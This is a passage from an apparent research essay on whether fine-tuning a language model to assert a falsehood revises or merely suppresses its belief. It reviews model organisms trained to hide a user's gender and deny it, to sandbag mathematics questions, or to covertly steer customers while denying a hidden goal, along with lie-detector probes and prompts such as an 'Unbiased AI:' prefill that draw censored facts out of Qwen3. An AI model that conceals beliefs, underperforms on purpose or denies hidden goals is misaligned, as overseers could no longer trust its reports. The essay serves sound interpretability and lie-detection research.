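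Cooney and his coauthors built 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models that reason in writing. For the gender organisms, they wrote a system prompt telling the model that the user was female (or male), to think about this whenever it was relevant, and to deny knowing it if asked. They collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions and had another model tidy them. They discarded any reply whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without the system prompt.

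Written reasoning is weak evidence by itself in this case, because the model was trained to produce it. A model could produce "the user is female" as readily as the sky model produces "green". So the researchers tested the organisms on unfamiliar tasks that depend on the user's gender without asking about it, such as the French translations described earlier. The organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B behaved consistently with the hidden belief in 60 percent of cases on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78 percent. An earlier organism by other researchers, trained to treat the user as male, did so in 49 percent of cases, and an earlier female version still treated the user as male in 23 percent. A separate organism, trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English, reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of unfamiliar mathematics questions.

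Even a perfect model organism would score below 100 percent, because it can often answer acceptably without using the user's gender. The male versions are also less informative than the female ones, because a translator with no belief about the speaker's gender will often default to masculine forms.

These organisms are the clearest cases of suppression available. The hidden belief guides their behavior on tasks that the trainers did not include, and their written reasoning includes the decision to deny it. But their case differs from the sky model's because the ordinary Qwen models had no opinion about the user's gender. The same training implanted the belief and taught the models to deny it. The organisms therefore show that a network can hold a belief and conceal it, but not that training a model to assert a falsehood usually leaves its old belief held but concealed.

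### Lie detectors on trained denials

If the organisms are concealing something, we might expect lie detectors that work on other liars to catch them. Cooney and colleagues compared how well detectors worked on these organisms and on models prompted to lie. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

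| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe (Cooney and colleagues' own) | Activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no answers to 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers fitted each detector separately to each organism, so the drop didn't come from using an old probe on changed weights. Part of it came from badly placed thresholds. On a ranking measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75 percent of the time, down from 91 percent, so it retained some information about lying.

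To test whether the fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the original gender instructions as a system prompt. The Apollo probe was at chance here too, so it seems to fail on this kind of lie whether the lie is prompted or trained in. Their own probe scored 0.85, far better than on the fine-tuned versions, so training the same denial into the weights changed something that the probe relied on. The trained denial may have become partly a reflex, with less of the internal state that accompanies a knowing lie. Or the model may still know it is lying, and a probe fitted on prompted lies may no longer detect that state. The scores fit both explanations, so they don't show that the organisms are sincere.

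A fourth detector, a separate model that reads the organism's written reasoning, scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues say this score is partly an artifact, because they had kept only organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

This is an instance of the circularity mentioned earlier, since researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method already exposes. Suppose two sky models both hide "blue", but only the first ever mentions it in its written reasoning. Only that model would enter the collection of verified liars. Cooney and colleagues also raise the possibility that making a lie visible to one method makes it easier to detect with others, in which case detectors would look better in tests than they are. The circularity limits what researchers can verify, but it is no reason to think that the second sky model has no belief.

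### A case that nobody built for research

Some models deny things they seem to know even though no researcher set this up. Models from Chinese developers often refuse, deflect or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that usually give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally give true ones.

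The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times, and kept the 100 it answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. They took more than 1,500 facts for the true answers from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check them. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, these facts include the use of candles and the image of Tank Man.

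They then tried ways of getting the models to tell the truth. Three worked best:

- They gave the model plain text to continue, without the formatting that marks a chat. In one version the text was a transcript in which a censored system dodges the question, followed by the words "Unbiased AI:".
- They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the context window before asking.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the sensitive subjects.

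The fine-tuning result is the most useful for telling suppression from revision. The training examples contained nothing about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, so the facts the model then reported must already have been in its weights. This resembles retraining the sky model only on neighboring subjects and checking whether "blue" returns.

When asked whether one of their own replies was false, the censored models also did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A model that had revised its belief should have called the false reply true, and one with no information on the subject should have guessed. So suppression is the best description for these questions.

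It is less clear that the models believe the truth. Their original training text presumably included both official Chinese accounts and foreign ones, and a model that can predict both kinds of author can produce either account on request. The words "Unbiased AI:" are a request for a particular kind of speaker. In the transcripts, the model often included the false claims as well, presenting them as what a censored system would say. On Andreas's account, the truthful reply and the false one come from two simulated speakers, and each speaker may be sincere. The models' judgments of their own replies are evidence against this, but a model makes these judgments in a separate step, so they don't show that it took the reply to be false while writing it. This evidence would settle the matter only under the any-context definition of lying.

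The mixture of true and false answers is also hard to read as a degree of belief because, as in the earlier toy model, a firm belief under strong trained pressure to deny it could produce the same rate as a weaker belief under weaker pressure. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten replies, they counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it, and as a lie if it contradicted it more often. Nothing about belief justifies putting the line at half, and the rule can give opposite verdicts on two models that differ by a single reply.

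None of the methods removed false answers completely. If the censorship only hid intact knowledge, removing it should restore the true answers everywhere. The methods may have removed it only partly. On some questions, the training may instead have weakened the knowledge itself, or the model may never have had it. The comparison with GPT-4.1-mini can't rule out that last possibility because the two models learned from different text. A single model may be hiding its belief about one event and have lost or changed its belief about another.

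An indirect test would help separate these explanations. The 90 questions ask openly about sensitive subjects, where censorship training has the most effect. Researchers could instead ask a model to date a photograph from the clothes, banners and buildings described in its caption, or to explain why a florist in Hong Kong used to sell out of white flowers in early June. If the true account guided these answers while the model still denied it when asked directly, the case for suppression would no longer depend on prompts that ask the model to answer as someone else.

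## What probes and relearning can establish

The florist question would still test only what the model writes, and a model that hides its belief thoroughly could deliberately answer it wrong. Probes and relearning tests depend less on the model's cooperation, but both support narrower conclusions than people often draw from them.

### What a probe's reading supports

A high score from a truth probe for "the sky is green" shows only that the network's activations resemble those for statements researchers labeled true. To conclude more, researchers have to check that the probe works on subjects it was not fitted on. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, fitted probes on three of four sets of true and false statements, tested them on the fourth, and rotated the sets. If a probe passes, information about truth is available at the point in the network's processing where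 the probe was applied.

The model may still not use this information in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the answers of six open models, before and after post-training (the stages of fine-tuning that turn a text predictor into an assistant). Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained negations. Yet several of the models did not use this information until post-training taught them to.

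Another of Laubrock's experiments resembles assertion fine-tuning. He asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text. He then fine-tuned copies of a model on identical data, except that some copies were also trained on 2,000 correct answers about news texts. These answers improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves hardly changed. So a modest number of trained answers can change how a model uses a representation to reply while leaving the representation in place.

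If training on "green" worked this way, a probe would still classify "the sky is blue" as true. That would be evidence against revision, but it would not distinguish suppression from a conditioned reflex.

### When the representation moves

A probe multiplies activations by fixed numbers, so it can fail if fine-tuning changes which activations carry the information. Suppose a network has two units, and before fine-tuning true statements produce the activations (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). A probe that reads only the first unit separates them. If fine-tuning moves the distinction to the second unit, so that true statements produce (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1), the old probe gives every statement a score of zero, although the network distinguishes true from false as clearly as before.

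Something similar happens in real networks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which rotates, stretches and shifts one set of activations to line up with another, restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Fitting the map required running both versions of the model on the same texts, but no labels.

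*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews research suggesting that probes fitted on a base model often work on its chat version. But fine-tuning can preserve most of a representation while changing the parts that the training targets. The sky model's training targets the sky's color, so a probe for that color may not transfer.

Researchers can check for this problem by fitting a new probe on the fine-tuned model. They should leave statements about the sky out of the probe's training data, since it would otherwise learn whatever label they gave those statements.

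Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar check on models they had trained to act on claims placed between special markers. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words those activations make more likely. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model read a claim in its prompt.

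| Model | Claim in the prompt | Words for falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
| Original model | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | False claims it was not trained on | 0.324 |
| Trained to act on claims between markers | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to act on claims between markers | True | 0.010 |

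Sutradhar and Roger had fitted the lens on the original model, so the low counts might have meant only that the lens no longer worked on the trained models. But they got the same results when they fitted a separate lens on each trained model, so a moved representation is unlikely to explain the low counts.

### When the probe tracks something other than belief

A low count could also come from the markers. Sutradhar and Roger placed false statements in the system prompt with and without the markers. The original model averaged 1.46 words for falsity with them and 1.74 without. The trained models averaged almost zero with them and 0.31 to 0.34 without. So training made the models less likely to register any false statement in the system prompt as false, and the markers removed most of the remaining words for falsity. Either a model that believed each claim or one that had learned to take anything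 between the markers as given would produce these numbers.

They also tested whether the readout matched how firmly the models held the claims. They asked about 80 claims in four conversations each, then told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The original model asserted the false claim throughout in 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the model trained on documents and 55 percent for the version that was also rewarded for not citing the prompt. So the models in which the readout registered less falsity held the claims more often.

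Within the document-trained model, however, the readout did not predict which claims the model would maintain after the rebuttals (correlation 0.03, 95 percent interval −0.20 to 0.26). In the rewarded version the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to give up claims that it registered as more false. The document-trained model's readouts may all have been too close to zero to show a relationship. Even so, that model failed to maintain its claims in about half the conversations although its activations showed almost no sign of disbelief, so a model can represent a claim as true without holding it firmly.

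Training on false documents can also make a model generally more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" a probability of 0.8 percent on average, while models trained on documents about a single false claim gave it 34 percent. A probe might therefore give "the sky is green" a higher score partly because the fine-tuned model has become less critical of everything. Researchers can detect this by comparing its score with the scores of falsehoods the training never mentioned.

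Public opinion also remains a problem, since a probe that tracks what most people accept will favor "blue" whatever the model believes. A better test would use a question on which the public has no opinion, such as whether a particular model has a hidden goal.

*Telling FIBS* reports such a test. It defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. It counts a model as believing a claim in a given context if the context contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a tool's output that states it; if the model asserts the claim once researchers remove a pressure that they expect to make it say otherwise; or if, as described earlier, the model does well on training text that requires it to have internalized the claim.

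This definition is useful for labeling examples but doesn't settle the sky case. If training built the pressure to say "green" into the weights, editing the prompt can't remove it. If the model still predicts ordinary text about the sky well after fine-tuning, that supports crediting it with "blue". And because any one condition is enough, a prompt containing a false weather report could result in the model being credited with both colors.

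The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts. About half contained a falsehood, which usually contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Because the probes might have learned only to notice contradictions, the researchers tested them on two models that each denied having the same hidden goal. One model was lying and the other was telling the truth, but their transcripts were structurally identical. A probe scored a lie above an honest denial 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither the text nor public opinion could explain this result.

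This is much more encouraging than the UK AI Security Institute's results with its own detectors, although the scores are not directly comparable. For five of the eight model organisms, the probe ranked lies above honest denials between 90 and 99.7 percent of the time. For the two trained to hide their user's gender, it did so 81 and 83 percent of the time. But a much simpler method did as well overall. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method's median score was 91.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for the probe.

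In one of the organisms, the probe's result depended on context. The researchers trained this model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest answers, the probe flagged 94 percent of its denials to enterprise customers and 2 percent of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona that serves free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. We may thus learn little about the model's state in one conversation from a reading taken in another.

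The other organism deliberately underperforms on mathematics questions. The probe scored 63 percent on this model's denials, little better than chance. The researchers argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has a hidden goal when asked about one, and they support this with evidence from another tool that interprets activations. Their explanation is plausible, but a probe can't be tested if every failure is blamed on the label. The score rose to 93 percent when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. But that example may have created the belief the probe detected, because it gives the model evidence about its own behavior.

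### When the question creates the state

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "deferred commitment" for a related mistake, treating a model's later report as evidence that the reported state existed earlier. A model's state during a conversation depends on its weights and the text so far. A new question adds text, so the answer reflects a new state.

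Shkolnikov demonstrated this with a guessing game in which he told two open models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had identical text up to that point, so every run was in the same state and none could have contained its own secret choice. When he asked the models what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options.

As a control, Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the prompt. When asked, the models gave that choice a probability of about 99.9 percent. Other researchers had reported that models' beliefs about their secrets drift during such games. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift when no secret existed, but it fell almost to zero when one did.

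The argument is weaker against standing beliefs. A model's knowledge of the sky is in its weights, which are the same in every run, so identical runs are no evidence that it lacks a belief. The warning does apply to probes that read activations after a follow-up question such as "did you lie?", as several detectors do. The model might not compare "green" with what it knows until it reads that question. Similarly, a person who recites a slogan without thinking isn't lying, even if she realizes that it is false when someone asks.

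Researchers can avoid this by reading the activations at the point where the model produces "green". Information in these networks passes only from earlier words to later ones, so a later question can't change those activations. But on the UK AI Security Institute's organisms, a probe that read activations during the answer did worse than one that read them after a follow-up question. The first probe may be less sensitive, or the follow-up question may create part of the signal that the second one detects.

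As a further control, researchers could let the sky model answer "green" in one conversation, insert the same answer into the transcript themselves in another, and then ask the model in both whether it lied. If the probe gave the same reading both times, it would be detecting the model's assessment of a sentence in the transcript, which may not reflect what the model knew when it answered.

A probe reading that correctly detects a known falsehood doesn't show that the model is trying to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov tested for that intent separately by having two models play a trading system that had acted on secret information. They were more inclined to deny having the information when the prompt said their manager didn't know about it than when she already knew. A reflex to deny would not depend on what the listener knew. The difference averaged 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in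 the other, but it was much smaller when he worded the question negatively. Researchers could make the same comparison with a model trained to deny something its users might or might not know.

### What retraining can bring back

A probe can also fail to find information that the weights still hold. Unlearning is training intended to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a dangerous weapon. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models treated with one unlearning method, yet carefully designed prompts can still extract the supposedly removed knowledge.

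Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model had really lost the answer, nobody could work out from its weights which year it had once learned. They write this as

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the right answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterward, and I is the information that one quantity carries about another.

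Nobody can directly calculate whether a large network's weights still contain information it was trained to unlearn, so researchers developed a test. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and trained a model to unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so if it got them right, the information must still have been in its weights.

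In their main experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they retrained each unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after every unlearning method they tested, provided that the unlearning hadn't damaged other abilities. One of the methods trained the model on incorrect answers, much as assertion fine-tuning does. Their results also suggest that facts taught in a later round of fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from the original training. "The sky is blue" comes from the original training, so it should be among the hardest facts to remove.

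The sky's color is a poor subject for this test, though, because a model could work it out from what it knows about scattered light. A better test of assertion fine-tuning would be to train the model to assert several hundred wrong dates, correct some of them, and see whether it also goes back to giving the correct dates for the rest.

Later studies have varied the retraining data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares retraining on the forgotten material, on material the model was supposed to keep, and on unrelated text. If unrelated text brings a fact back, the retraining can't have taught it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery to similar sentence structure, more than to similar subject matter. Retraining on "What color is a lemon?" might therefore restore "blue" as the answer to "What color is the sky?" when retraining on an essay about the weather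 would not. Researchers who tried only the essay could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the fact.

Gains from retraining are also hard to compare when models start from different accuracies, such as 30 percent and 50 percent after unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to models with nearly identical accuracy after unlearning, and found that its addition to the unlearning method still reduced recovery.

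Some newer methods resist retraining more strongly. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the knowledge that a method called JensUn++ targeted did not resurface after retraining on harmless data. But failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence than recovering it, because a method may only have made the fact harder to reach. Deeb and Roger note that some methods deliberately make further fine-tuning slower or harder.

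Work outside language models supports the same conclusion as Deeb and Roger's results. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and could restore most of the supposedly forgotten information. Most of the methods had changed only the classifier's boundaries between categories. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that changing only the last stage of a network can hide information from the output while leaving it in the earlier layers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so the argument shows that suppression is possible, but not that it always happens.

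### How long the old information survives

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how quickly networks lose a behavior and the information behind it during training. They trained small networks on sequences from an invented grammar that offered several ways to write each symbol, then continued training on sequences that used only half of these options. The networks quickly stopped producing the omitted options, but they could still interpret them in a text and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

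The two losses depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Luo and colleagues used an optimizer that makes each adjustment roughly η in size. If t adjustments all push a weight in the same direction, they move it about ηt. If their directions are random, they move it only about η√t. To move it a distance d therefore takes

t = d/η steps in the first case, and t = (d/η)² in the second.

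With a learning rate ten times smaller, a steady push takes ten times as many steps to move the weights the same distance, and random drift takes a hundred times as many. The time taken to suppress the deleted options scaled like a steady push, while the time taken to lose the underlying representations scaled like random drift. A penalty for moving far from the original weights delayed or prevented this loss, which is further evidence that what survives fine-tuning depends partly on such constraints.

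A network trained on English and French and then only on English showed a similar pattern. It almost stopped producing French well before step 100 of the English-only training, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. When the researchers reintroduced French before the deterioration, the network recovered it immediately. After the deterioration, it was much less able to relearn French. An experiment with English and Turkish gave similar results, but two larger models for writing code showed the effect only in limited cases.

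If this applies to assertion fine-tuning, two sky models that both always answer "green" could differ in whether they retain "blue" because one was trained for longer or at a higher learning rate. The experiments don't quite cover this case, because Luo and colleagues mainly studied training that leaves something out, whereas assertion fine-tuning contradicts what the model learned before.

### A model that never knew the fact

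Speed of relearning is harder to interpret than recovery on untrained facts, because true claims fit the rest of what a model knows. A model that had never read about the sky's color might still learn "blue" faster than "green", since it knows that air scatters blue light. The color of a made-up planet is therefore too weak a baseline, because nothing else the model knows supports any particular answer. Even a model that had completely lost "blue" might relearn it faster than it learned the planet's color.

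A proper control would be a model that never knew the sky's color but is otherwise the same and has also been through the training on "green". Psychologists measure a person's memory of forgotten material by how much less practice they need to learn it again. The researchers behind *Lost but not erased* (2026) use this measure, known as savings, to test speech models for traces of a forgotten language. For a fine-tuned model it would be

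savings = 1 − (examples the tested model needs) / (examples the control needs).

Suppose the sky model needs 20 examples to return to "blue", a claim about the made-up planet takes 200, and a model that never knew the sky's color needs 40. The sky model then needs 90 percent fewer examples than the planet claim takes, but only 50 percent fewer than the model that never knew the color. The planet comparison overstates the memory because it includes the advantage that any true claim would have, even one the model had never learned.

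Invented facts make such controls much easier to build. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used TOFU, a collection of facts about fictitious authors. The researchers retrained models on the forgotten facts and compared the results with a model never trained on them. Models treated with three standard methods, one of which trains a model to say it doesn't know, recovered the facts rapidly. The researchers' own method slowed the recovery but did not match the model that had never learned the facts.

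Building the same control for the sky would be expensive, because researchers would have to remove every mention of the sky's color from a huge training corpus and train a new model on the rest. One control might not be enough. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the outcome of unlearning depends on the order of a model's training data. Researchers would need several controls trained on data in different orders, and the sky model would have to relearn "blue" faster than all of them.

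### From stored to believed

With good controls, relearning can show that the weights still hold the information that the sky is blue, but not that the model believes it. An astronomer who learned Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes around the earth, may remember how to calculate with it long after she has accepted that it is wrong. She would relearn the details much faster than a beginner, but that wouldn't show she had secretly believed in it all along. Similarly, a model that has revised its belief would relearn slowly only if the training had also removed the old information.

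The sky model still has to represent the claim that the sky is blue to argue against a user who makes it. The network trained only on English continued for a while to interpret French after it had stopped writing any. Similarly, a model might still understand "the sky is blue" and what would follow from it without treating it as true.

Deeb and Roger's test has this limit too. Suppose a historian accepts a new source that corrects 785 dates, then learns that 628 of the corrections were wrong. She would reasonably stop trusting the source and return to the old dates for the other 157. This would show that she still remembered the old dates, but she may have sincerely believed the new ones in the meantime. A model that recovers dates it was not retrained on might be doing something similar. Or it might have learned only to stop giving wrong answers, which would fit suppression better.

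Researchers could test how much the speed of relearning reveals about belief by comparing two models. One would have learned a false claim from varied documents, such as the false baking temperature discussed earlier, and the other would have been trained only to state the same claim when asked. Researchers would retrain both toward the truth with the same data. If the second model returned to the true temperature much faster, slow relearning would be some evidence that fine-tuning had changed a model's belief. If both returned equally fast, relearning could establish only what the weights had stored.

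To decide whether stored information is a belief, researchers would have to apply, before any retraining, the editing test described earlier. If the old information affects nothing the model does in any context, it is at most a memory, however quickly retraining revives it.

A relearning test could be more decisive if it failed to recover "blue". A model can't be hiding a belief if it no longer has the information that the belief requires. Most assertion fine-tuning is not designed to resist retraining, so this failure would be better evidence of loss after such fine-tuning than after a method like JensUn++. Researchers would still have to try retraining data with different sentence structures and check that the same procedure can recover a fact they know the model is suppressing.

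## How to judge a case when behavior, probes and relearning disagree

Even careful tests can give conflicting results. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model's recipes, its description of itself and a probe on its activations then supported three different conclusions about what it had learned.

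Agarwal trained the model in two ways. In the first, the original model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. The model then trained on the altered recipes, which never mentioned a ban. In the second, the model wrote eight recipes for each dish and received a reward for each recipe equal to the share of the five banned ingredients it left out. Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 other dishes. The table gives averages over three training runs.

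| Question (shortened) | What Agarwal counted | Before training | Trained on examples | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you put in this dish? | Answers that omit all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a chef put in the traditional dish? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? | Average number of the five named | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
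| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which ones? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The trained models avoided the ingredients but seldom listed them. Mixing 20 examples of a correct list into the training data did not raise the average number named. Yet when Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would personally use, its answers correctly predicted what its recipes would contain or omit 87.8 percent of the time. The best probe, which read the activations before the model began a recipe, was 83.8 percent accurate. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient is 77.4 percent accurate, so the probe added only 6.4 points. Even that gain may have nothing to do with the ban, because the probe could have merely learned to recognize cuisines. A Scandinavian salmon dish, for example, contains no soy sauce whether or not the model is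 avoiding it.

The self-report and probe figures also may not describe a successfully trained model. Garlic was missing from only 19 percent of the recipes behind them, which does not fit a model that omits all five ingredients 90 percent of the time. Agarwal doesn't say which model wrote those recipes.

The fall from 65 to 19 percent in the last row of the table is also easy to misread. Agarwal describes it as a loss of the ability to report constraints, but the untrained model had no constraints to report. It was told in the question that it had some, and it presumably guessed common ingredients. Without the untrained model's score, a reader might have taken 19 percent as a sign of modest self-knowledge.

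The question about chefs is closest to the sky case. Before training, the model said that chefs use these ingredients, and afterward it mostly left them out. It might have changed its belief about traditional cooking, or it might have learned not to produce certain words. Agarwal favors the second explanation, which fits the larger effect of the reward, since the reward depended only on the absence of those words. Researchers could test this explanation by asking whether someone with a dairy allergy can eat a traditional croissant, which the model could answer correctly without writing "butter". They could also retrain the model to mention garlic in chefs' recipes and see whether butter came back too. Agarwal ran neither test, so the study doesn't show whether the model's belief about chefs survived.

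### What each view makes of the main patterns

The four views of belief can lead to different verdicts on the same results, but they agree more often than their definitions suggest. The table applies when the sky model answers "green" to direct questions, as assertion fine-tuning is designed to make it do. Researchers must also have made the basic checks on the probe and on relearning, such as fitting a new probe after training.

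| Other results | Internal states | Dispositions | Contexts, fragments or personas | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks "green", probe "green", slow relearning | Revision | Revision | Revision in the contexts tested | Revision |
| Indirect tasks "green", probe "green", fast relearning | Revision, with "blue" kept as a memory | Revision | Revision in the contexts tested | Revision |
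| Indirect tasks "blue", probe "blue", fast relearning | Suppression if "blue" helps to produce the denial, otherwise probably a reflex | In between, or suppression if something excuses the denial | Suppression if "blue" guides the direct answer, otherwise a split between contexts | A belief in "blue", with a motive or habit of saying "green" |
| Indirect tasks "blue", probe "green", fast relearning | No verdict until editing shows which state the model uses | In between, unless something excuses the denial | Perhaps "green" when asked and "blue" in other tasks | Suppression if a motive explains the answers, otherwise perhaps a tie |
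| Indirect tasks "green", probe "blue", fast relearning | Suppression if "blue" guides a cover story | Revision, unless some condition would bring out "blue" | Revision in the contexts tested, with others left to check | Revision, unless the model's reaction to evidence points to "blue" |
| Indirect tasks split without a pattern, probe weak or unstable, uneven relearning | Perhaps no belief about the sky | In between | A separate belief in each context, if the divisions predict anything | Perhaps no fact |

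When the indirect tasks and the probe both favor "green", the case counts as revision on all four views, whether relearning is fast or slow. The views differ most over a possible thorough concealer, a model that acts on "green" everywhere although the probe favors "blue".

Most of the conditional verdicts depend on one of the further tests described earlier, such as editing the "blue" state, removing the model's reason to say "green" or giving it new evidence. Researchers who disagree about the nature of belief can therefore often agree on which test to run next.

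### Weighing the results for the sky model

The invented results for the sky model match the fourth row. Bayes' rule shows how much these results should count for or against each explanation. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) P(E | H) / Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ).

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the tests, and P(E | H) is the probability of the results if the hypothesis is true. The sum covers all the hypotheses. Suppose these are suppression, revision and a mixed state, and researchers think them equally likely before the tests. The direct answer doesn't favor any hypothesis, because the training would produce "green" in all three cases. The probabilities for the other results below are invented.

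| Result | If suppression | If revision | If a mixed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect answers use "blue" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probe favors "green" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Relearning is fast | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| All three (the product) | 0.216 | 0.048 | 0.200 |
| Probability after the tests | 47% | 10% | 43% |

The three products add up to 0.464, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. The evidence lowers the probability of revision from 33 percent to 10 percent, mainly because a model that had changed its belief would rarely use "blue" in indirect tasks. But it hardly separates suppression from a mixed state. Their products, 0.216 and 0.200, have a ratio of only 1.08, so a small change in any of the invented numbers would reverse their order.

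Multiplying the numbers assumes that the results are independent once we know which hypothesis is true, and this assumption is easy to violate. If the model picked blue paint in ten orders and researchers counted each order as a separate indirect test, the probability of suppression would rise to 99 percent. But a model in a mixed state might use "blue" for every paint order and "green" for something else, so ten orders could be little more evidence than one. Ten different kinds of task would be better evidence.

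The result also depends on what the probe detects. If it only tracks what the model has learned to say, it will favor "green" under every hypothesis and should drop out of the calculation. The probability of suppression then rises to 61 percent, with 34 percent for a mixed state and 5 percent for revision. Adding a conditioned reflex as a fourth hypothesis lowers the probability of suppression, because a reflex could predict all three results about as well. If the four hypotheses start out equally likely, suppression and reflex each get 32 percent, a mixed state 29 percent, and revision 7 percent.

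A test whose likely result differs between suppression and a mixed state would be more useful than repeating the old ones. Suppose researchers convincingly tell the model that nobody wants it to say "green" anymore, and it switches to "blue". If the chance of this switch is 0.7 under suppression, 0.05 under revision and 0.2 in a mixed state, the original probabilities change to 78 percent for suppression, 1 percent for revision and 21 percent for a mixed state.

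These calculations can't show that there is no fact about what the model believes, because they assume that exactly one of three distinct hypotheses is true. The 43 percent measures the researchers' uncertainty about which one is true, not how close the model is to a mixed state. If suppression and a mixed state were only two ways of describing the same network, Bayes' rule would still give each a probability, even though there would be no fact about which was true. Adding "no fact" as a fourth hypothesis wouldn't solve this, because it makes no predictions of its own about paint orders or probes.

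### A procedure for conflicting results

Researchers should start by specifying which entity and context they are asking about. "Does the sky model believe that the sky is green?" could be about the network, the Assistant persona or a single conversation. A more exact question is whether the Assistant, when it tells a customer that the sky is green under a particular system prompt, relies on the information that the sky is blue. Being this specific resolves some conflicts, because a probe reading from a chat and a paint order from a separate task may each be accurate evidence about its own context.

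They should then state what decision depends on the answer. A theater that wants the right paint needs to know only what the model orders. A developer who wants to restore "blue" needs to know how much retraining this takes and whether the change lasts. Someone who wants to use the model as a known liar, to test a lie detector, needs evidence that it holds the contrary belief at the moment when it says "green". This last use requires the strongest evidence, and knowing what the model orders isn't enough.

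The next step is to validate each measure on controls where the answer is known. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two standards from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree. Discriminant validity means that they agree with each other more than with measures of something else. A probe for belief should therefore match the model's indirect answers about the colors of lemons and grass, which the fine-tuning did not target. It should match those answers more closely than it tracks the wording of the question or how often a claim appears in print.

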